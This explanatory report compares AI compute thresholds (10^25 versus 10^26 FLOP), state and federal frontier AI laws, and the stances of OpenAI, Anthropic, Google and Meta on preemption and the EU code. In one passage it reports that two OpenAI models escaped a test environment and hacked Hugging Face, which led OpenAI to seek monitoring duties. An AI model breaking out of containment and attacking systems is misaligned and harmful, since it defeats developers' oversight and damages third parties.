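# AI companies and investors on differing compute thresholds and fragmented AI rules

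## Which compute thresholds do governments use?

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies, or is presumed to apply, to an AI model. During training, a developer runs the model on very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Lawmakers use these thresholds to place duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, without placing them on every developer. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have compute thresholds. The EU's main threshold is a tenth of the others, and the duties also differ, so the same model can carry heavy obligations in the EU and none in California.

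AI developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, argue about whether compute is a sensible trigger for these rules, what the threshold should be, and which government should set it. A company can accept a law's threshold but oppose the duties it imposes, or accept both but want them to come from Congress instead of a state legislature.

### Counting FLOP

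One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The thresholds count the total number of operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the hardware runs. A data centre that sustains 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^26 in about 116 days, and one twice as fast reaches it in about 58.

People often confuse FLOP, a total number of operations, with FLOPS, which means operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines its thresholds as rates per second, but the statutes use total operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's transparency law for frontier developers, puts the threshold at more than 10^26 operations in total, and counts operations on whole numbers as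 well as floating-point ones.

The training compute for a large language model is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

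Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total, which is nearly four times the EU's 10^25 threshold for the strictest duties and 38% of California's 10^26 threshold. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model could in principle still exceed its threshold. Meta would need to add more than 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of further training, over one and a half times the compute used in the original run.

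Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers largely because a developer chooses N and D before training starts, so it can use the formula to estimate in advance whether a law will apply. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the law's threshold. The act requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can learn their status early, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets the first two criteria better than the third, because many developers do not publish their totals.

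Compute also tracks capability, though only roughly. Among models built with similar methods, larger training runs have tended to produce more capable ones. But as methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops marking the level of ability lawmakers had in mind. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) identifies two more problems. Developers can derive a small model from a large one, for instance by distillation (training the small model on the large one's outputs), and keep much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Newer reasoning models also use much of their compute to answer queries, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

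The same think tank sees no strong technical basis for the current definitions. That criticism seems fair when applied to the particular numbers. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. No model on the market had reached it then, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025.

### Thresholds and duties

For the three states, the table draws on the statutes, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

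| Rule | Compute line (FLOP) | Duties above the line | Extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI (GPAI) models | 10^23, a Commission guideline | Technical documentation and a copyright policy, among others | No money test | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, GPAI models with systemic risk | 10^25, a presumption | Model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No money test | August 2025 |
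| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | No money test | October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | Published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, regular reports on internal use | January 2026 |
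| New York RAISE Act, final version | Above 10^26 | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Transparency report at release, incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement, fees and a yearly independent audit | Disclosure January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
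| South Korea, decree under the AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further criteria on how advanced and risky the system is | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life, incident monitoring and response | No money test | January 2026 |

Under the three state laws, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. CSIS conflates the two tiers when it describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers meet the revenue test.

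There is something to be said for the CSIS shorthand, all the same. The civil penalty clauses in California and New York name only large frontier developers, so the start-up has duties but no such fine hanging over it. (In California its employees can still sue over retaliation.)

CSIS also gets one date and one deadline wrong. It says SB 53 applies from January 2027, but the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says it took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS groups Illinois with the states that typically allow 15 days to report an incident, but the enacted Illinois law allows 72 hours.

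New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. An earlier version of the act combined a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one of $100 million in compute costs, as California's vetoed SB 1047 had done, and separately covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. They removed the cost test and the reference to distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

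Illinois then adopted the same threshold with a heavier duty. Under SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, the auditor gets access to unredacted safety documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires this. State laws therefore differ even where their thresholds match, and a company that objects to SB 315 may still accept the 10^26 threshold.

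All three states allow compliance with a federal standard to replace compliance with some or all of their own rules. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois would accept it in place of the whole act if the federal standard includes audits at least as strict as the state's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, endorses their common core and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a fast-changing technology.

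The EU's 10^25 threshold works differently from a state threshold. A model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This lets the EU regulate small but dangerous models, but it makes the rules somewhat less predictable because developers can't tell from compute alone whether a model will be covered.

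The EU can also change its threshold more easily than California can. The Commission may amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act lists gains in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. The Center for Data Innovation still gave the figure as 10^25 in August 2026. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make a change. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the statute requires them to align with any federal definition that fits the statute's purposes.

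Compute thresholds are rare elsewhere. Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and China's 2023 measures on generative AI services have none. The UK had not passed a frontier AI law by the end of 2025 and relied on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute.

### Common duties, different scope

CSIS's main finding is that governments largely agree on how to govern frontier models but disagree on what to govern. Four measures recur across the frameworks it compares: a written safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks. CSIS attributes the agreement to governments, companies and researchers influencing one another. Many of the same experts and firms took part in the European and American processes, and drafters on both sides had Biden's order to refer to.

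Governments disagree about which models and harms to cover. The state laws define catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. CSIS finds that the European list is wider and includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

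It is less clear how much wider the EU's rules are. The Center for Data Innovation reads the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties, as concentrating on four risks: those same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. On that reading, only manipulation is missing from the American list. The EU's incident-reporting rules go further and cover serious harm to fundamental rights, property or the environment.

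### How many models are above each line?

CSIS cites the most recent count, from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. As of May 2026, Epoch tracked three models above the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25, bringing the total above the EU's threshold to roughly eighteen.

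These numbers are best read as minimums, because many developers do not disclose their compute and outsiders can count only the models they can estimate. No Anthropic or Google model is among the three, though both companies build frontier models. CSIS's inference that SB 53 would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI does not follow, because the law depends on how much compute a developer used, whether or not Epoch has estimated it.

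Epoch expects about 30 notable models to have crossed 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, which cites the projection, objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred. That is a real problem for the basic duties, but a smaller one for the states' heavier duties, because the revenue test limits those to high-revenue companies however many models cross the threshold. The EU has no revenue test, so it would have to rely on rebuttals or a higher threshold.

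### Federal law in the United States

Congress had enacted no binding compute threshold by December 2026, though bills were pending. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would use the states' 10^26 definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the three state laws, and identifies preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, as a sensitive issue for the draft's prospects. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, the draft would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties like California's or New York's. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and allow CAISI to set up a system of independent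 audits.

The federal government has a voluntary testing scheme in which participating companies give it access to their models before release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the scheme is based on an executive order that the White House issued at the start of June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its proposal for a federal framework. CAISI also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

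The US government can act against particular models without a general compute threshold. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Developers can calculate whether a planned training run will cross 10^26 FLOP, but they have no comparable way to predict such a directive.

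## How would OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reconcile differing rules?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said they want national rules for frontier AI, but they disagree about what the states should do until Congress writes them. OpenAI wants states to copy one another, Anthropic wants them free to go further, and Google wants federal law to displace state laws. The companies have said much less about compute thresholds. In their main policy papers, only Anthropic proposes its own threshold, which is the EU's 10^25 FLOP rather than the 10^26 in the state laws.

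### OpenAI's 2025 letter to California

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom proposing a way to avoid duplicate rules. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer signed a parallel framework such as the EU's GPAI Code of Practice or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI would have qualified under either option, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code and had already agreed to work with CAISI.

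Lehane argued that the EU code already contained requirements similar to those California was considering, and that federal testers could use sensitive information and national security expertise that no state has. He also wanted to exempt smaller developers but gave no compute figure or other measure of size.

The offer seemed inconsistent with OpenAI's position that March, when it urged the Trump administration to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms (Fortune, 2025). That complaint was mainly about copyright, but five months later OpenAI was proposing a European code as a substitute for Californian law.

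Under Lehane's wording, a company would qualify just by signing a code, and he proposed no way for California to withdraw the status if the company then ignored its commitments. OpenAI could reply that signatories still answer to the European Commission, so California would be relying on another regulator and not just on a promise. That is a fair reply for the EU code, although the incident reports would go to Brussels rather than Sacramento.

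Lehane described OpenAI's own commitment to CAISI as covering evaluations of national security capabilities. A company could have such an agreement without publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers. Under the CAISI option, California would still have to count that company as compliant with a law that requires both.

Lehane's test is flawed, but recognising another government's rules could work with a better one. For each duty, a state could accept work done under another regime for as long as the company meets that regime's standard. SB 53 as enacted already does this for incident reporting.

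### OpenAI's turn to reverse federalism

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 and lost. It then began to argue that other states should match the law. Under this strategy, which OpenAI calls reverse federalism, states pass similar laws that together form a national standard in practice, and Congress then adopts it. According to Terms.Law (2026), OpenAI pressed New York's governor to align the RAISE Act with California's model rather than go further. It also joined Anthropic in backing Illinois's SB 315, even though that bill adds a yearly audit.

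OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) sets out the federal half of the plan. Congress would start from the requirements that the three state laws share, add to them, and preempt state laws aimed at the same frontier risks. States would keep their authority over matters such as youth protection and electricity policy. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and common standards would make the audits valid across jurisdictions. This is much better than the 2025 idea, because governments would accept an auditor's finding from another jurisdiction instead of a signature.

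The blueprint would also require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the agency has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI.

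OpenAI's blueprint gives no FLOP figure. It refers to "the most capable frontier models" and to developers above "specified capability thresholds", and leaves others to define both. All three state laws that it takes as a foundation use 10^26 FLOP, so OpenAI can presumably accept that number.

Six weeks later, Lehane (2026) narrowed the common core for states to published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He warned that further additions risked "policy creep" and a patchwork. He also argued that states should stay out of national security decisions and highly technical reviews because federal experts are better placed to handle them.

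On 21 August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, to catch serious incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

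Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, since smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He also thought the protections might be necessary. California could avoid much of the disadvantage to smaller companies by limiting the new duties to high-revenue developers, as it already does with its heavier duties.

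The request is harder to reconcile with reverse federalism. If California alone required monitoring during development, its law would no longer match New York's or Illinois's. OpenAI could say that the other states should follow California, as it presumably hopes they will follow Illinois on audits. But it has given no general rule for when a state may go first, so "alignment" can come to mean whatever OpenAI supports.

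### Anthropic's conditions for giving up state laws

Anthropic also expected at first that federal law would replace state law. In mid-2025, while Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the freeze but suggested that states pass narrow disclosure rules that would defer to a later federal standard. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he would accept preemption once Congress set that standard.

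Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed disclosure rules that a state, a country or an international body could adopt. It listed computing power, computing cost, evaluation results, revenue and research spending as possible criteria for coverage. The only example thresholds it gave were annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. Anthropic said these figures came from internal discussion and invited start-ups to comment.

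Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The company still thought frontier safety should be handled at the federal level, but it argued that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also argued that if disclosure stayed voluntary, a lab might cut back its safety reporting to keep up with rivals as competition intensified, while a state law would hold all labs to the same minimum.

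Anthropic had been more hesitant about SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Amodei had written to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. In 2025, Anthropic said the difference was that SB 53 relied on disclosure, while SB 1047 had relied on "prescriptive technical mandates". Both bills used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold can't explain why Anthropic was more supportive of SB 53. Anthropic called that threshold "an acceptable starting point", but cautioned that some powerful models might fall below it and asked that regulators be allowed to update the rules.

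By June 2026 it wanted a lower number. Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal duties apply to a developer that meets both of these tests:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

By Epoch AI's count, moving from California's compute threshold to Anthropic's would raise the number of models above it from three to about eighteen. The money test would instead loosen the rules for small companies, since a start-up below both dollar figures would have no duties, whereas the three states impose a few once it crosses 10^26 operations. The alternative spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no sales yet. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall over time and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

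Anthropic had also made its terms for preemption stricter. It says Congress should override state law only if the federal regime at least matches the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, which include independent evaluation and some way for government to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Anthropic leaves open whether an agency should act directly or have to go to court. Even then, it says, Congress should override state law only for the particular functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and complying with federal law should not give a company immunity under state law. The year before, Anthropic had warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

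Anthropic would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal law could therefore meet Anthropic's condition and still give developers more time to report than those two states do.

### Google and the benchmark alternative

Google has favoured preemption for longer and with fewer conditions. In its March 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan, it asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, so that companies would not face fragmented rules. Fortune reported that Google also used the submission to call for balanced copyright law and for privacy laws that exempt publicly available information.

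Google nevertheless signed the EU code that summer. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said he hoped the code would help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but he worried that it and the AI Act would slow development in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. He did not complain about the 10^25 threshold.

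In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most detailed proposal from anyone at Google, and it would not use compute thresholds at all. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American securities brokers under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Laboratories would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the American market.

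Benchmarks would catch the distilled models and reasoning models that a compute threshold can miss, provided those models scored well enough. But benchmarks are less predictable, because a developer has to build a model before it can learn the score, and Hassabis expects the tests to change perhaps every quarter. That is tolerable for a duty that starts 30 days before release. Benchmarks would be poorly suited to the monitoring that OpenAI wants in California, because that duty would apply during training.

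Hassabis does not mention state laws, but he hopes the American body will become the starting point for shared international standards. He told Axios that he had briefed European officials as well as the Trump administration (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Axios described the essay as a personal manifesto, so it is weaker evidence of Google's corporate position than the 2025 submission.

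OpenAI was moving in a similar direction internationally. Lehane wrote that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and share the technology with countries that followed them. In June, AI executives also proposed a plan for common standards to the G7 leaders. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept only if they and civil society joined the process and the resulting standards were enforceable. It identified a weakness similar to the one in OpenAI's 2025 letter, which is that a company can agree to a standard without anyone enforcing it.

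### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte-Trahan draft of 4 June 2026, gave the companies an actual preemption clause to respond to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use or deployment, and that the override would expire after three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft would also displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

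OpenAI was broadly favourable to the draft. Lehane called the work on it "a productive step forward" and thought many of its provisions deserved support. As OpenAI wants, the draft has Congress absorb the state laws before preempting them, although the blueprint has no equivalent of the three-year limit.

Anthropic published its own framework within a week of the draft. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) summarised the company's message as a call for Congress to leave state rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. The framework does not name the draft, but the draft does not meet Anthropic's conditions. The draft's threshold and core duties are close to those the states already have, and it would override the training-data law, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for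 Responsible Innovation, also complained to Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

Google's 2025 request for preemption, which the draft would partly grant, remains the best guide to its position. The trade group TechNet welcomed the draft as a help towards national rules that avoid a patchwork, but TechNet speaks for a whole industry, so its statement is weak evidence of any one company's view of the details.

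### When a state goes further: Massachusetts

Massachusetts has tested all three positions. In July 2026 its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading AI developers to have their models independently reviewed for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) contrasts these reviews with Illinois's yearly audits, which mainly check whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines and made the required disclosures. A Massachusetts evaluator would judge how dangerous the model is, whatever the company's guidelines say. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

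Anthropic supports the proposal and calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". That fits its view that states should act while Congress doesn't. The bill goes beyond Anthropic's federal proposal in one respect, since the company suggested risk reports every six months, with outside evaluators reviewing them.

OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that an Illinois audit was like a yearly car inspection, whereas the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defenders against cyberattacks. It sent its letters to legislators on 18 and 19 August, two or three days before it asked California to go beyond its existing law. The two requests are less contradictory than they may seem, because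 in California OpenAI wanted developers to monitor their own models, while Massachusetts would bring in outsiders to do the kind of technical review that OpenAI thinks belongs with federal experts.

Google opposes the Massachusetts bill, arguing that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves both the results and compliance uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. Anthropic acknowledged in its June framework that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist, but it would have developers start hiring evaluators within six months and let the profession grow from there. OpenAI would have CAISI write the standards and certify the assessors first. Google's objection is a good reason to expect uneven early reviews, but a weaker reason to wait for Congress,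 because nobody knows when it will act and evaluators may not develop good methods until someone pays them to do the work.

None of the companies' reported objections concern the compute threshold. An earlier version of the proposal, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), used 10^26 FLOP, as California does. The House version of the economic development bill has no frontier AI provisions, and a conference committee has been trying to reconcile it with the Senate version since 30 July. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reported that the talks were still stuck on 3 December and that the bill will die if the chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

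If the Senate's text survives, OpenAI's plan for interoperable audits would solve only part of the problem. Massachusetts would also require a yearly compliance review much like Illinois's, and one auditor's report could plausibly serve both states. But Illinois has no equivalent of the 120-day evaluations, so a developer would have no existing report to submit.

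## Why did Meta reject the EU code and withhold models?

Meta refused to sign the EU's GPAI Code of Practice in July 2025, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. It had also withheld its multimodal Llama models, which take images as well as text, from European developers since 2024. The two decisions had different causes, and the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold explains neither. Meta considered the code legally unclear and too broad, whereas its dispute over the models was mainly with Europe's data protection authorities.

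### What the code requires

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes its three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter gives practical ways to meet the AI Act's requirement for a policy on EU copyright law. Both are meant for every developer of GPAI models. The safety and security chapter covers how to assess and reduce systemic risk, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

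Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) also says that the Commission's enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in its own way and can expect more inspections.

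The Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, 3% would be roughly $4.9 billion. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it would normally first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments.

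The EU delayed other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change these dates. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Draft procedural rules from October 2026 would give the AI Office more time to impose fines. According to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), any of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limitation period, up to a total of ten years.

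Twenty-six companies were on the first list of signatories, as Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories:

- large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow;
- other model developers and smaller firms: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

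xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta signed nothing.

### Kaplan's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said it creates "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He thought this would slow frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build on frontier models. He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens and Airbus, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" (TipRanks). Kaplan did not name a particular measure or mention the compute threshold.

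The first objection, about legal uncertainty, has some merit, even though legal certainty is the main thing the Commission offers signatories. The Commission checks signatories against the code, so one that obeyed the Act but missed one of the code's additional measures could still attract the AI Office's attention. Meta avoids that risk by staying out, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough, with no agreed text to point to.

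Kaplan's second objection is easier to test, for example by comparing what the Act and the code require on external evaluation. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The article does not require outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory must normally use qualified independent evaluators in addition to its own. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

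Kaplan was right that the code goes further than the Act's wording, at least here. His phrase "far beyond" is harder to defend, because the Act already requires these evaluations and a guide to doing them well has to cover who should carry them out. The exceptions also soften the requirement considerably.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can adequately demonstrate compliance by following the code. This doesn't really answer Kaplan, because an adequate code can still demand more than the legal minimum. A better reply is that no company has to sign. xAI's partial signature suggests that Meta could have accepted the transparency and copyright chapters and avoided the external evaluators. Meta rejected all three chapters, so external evaluation was probably not its only objection.

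Staying out of the code also doesn't stop the Commission from asking a company about external evaluation. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These questions don't make external evaluation a requirement, but a non-signatory that has none will need a good explanation of its alternative.

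### The models Meta withheld

Meta decided to withhold models a year before Kaplan's statement. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its forthcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU because European regulators were too unpredictable. Llama 3.2, released that September, included two models that accepted images, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters. Meta's terms barred people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there from using these two models. The text-only models in the same release had no such restriction.

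Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025. Both models in that release were multimodal, so European developers lost access to all of it. The terms made an exception for the end users of finished products, so an American company could build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in Berlin, though a start-up there could not build one.

Meta's stated reason was data protection. It wanted to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including photos and their captions. Authorities in 11 member states objected to Meta collecting this data from people in the EU. Ireland's regulator, which oversees Meta because the company's European headquarters is there, asked it to suspend the training. TheDayAfterAI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance* directly links that request to Meta's decision to hold back the multimodal model.

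Meta did not plan to restrict the models in the UK, whose data protection law is nearly identical to the EU's. Its representative said British regulators had been clearer about what the law required. Meta's plan for the UK supports its account only weakly, because the UK had no AI Act, and a company worried about the Act would also have left the models unrestricted there.

Privacy concerns alone also don't easily explain the exception for end users, because a product built on the model would bring any personal data inside it to European customers. Meta may have wanted to pressure regulators as well as limit its legal risk.

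### Does the compute threshold explain it?

The EU's compute threshold probably did not drive the decision, because Meta released its largest model in Europe and withheld smaller ones. Llama 3.1 405B, which used nearly four times the threshold's compute, was available to European developers from July 2024, within a week of Meta's announcement about the multimodal models.

Compare Llama 4 Scout, which Meta barred them from using. Scout has 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for any one token, and the smaller number is what counts in the formula for training compute. Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens:

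6 × (1.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than half the EU's threshold. Llama 4 Maverick, the other model in the release, also uses 17 billion parameters at a time and had about 22 trillion training tokens, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24. (Neither total includes the compute for a much larger model, Behemoth, that Meta used to help train Maverick.)

The comparison shows that the threshold did not decide which Llama models Europeans could have. But the GPAI duties did not yet apply in 2024, so crossing the threshold placed no immediate obligations on Meta. The comparison therefore can't show what Meta would do once a model above the threshold carried enforceable duties.

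### Meta's 2026 models in Europe

Meta's conduct in 2026 is better evidence. Meta put its Muse Spark model on the EU market on 8 April, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure the AI Act requires. The training data included text, images, video and audio, some of it from Facebook and Instagram, the kind of material behind the 2024 dispute. On 7 December Meta launched a personal agent in the EU, announced in *Meet Muse* (2026). The agent runs on Muse Spark and is open to adults on phones and the web, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

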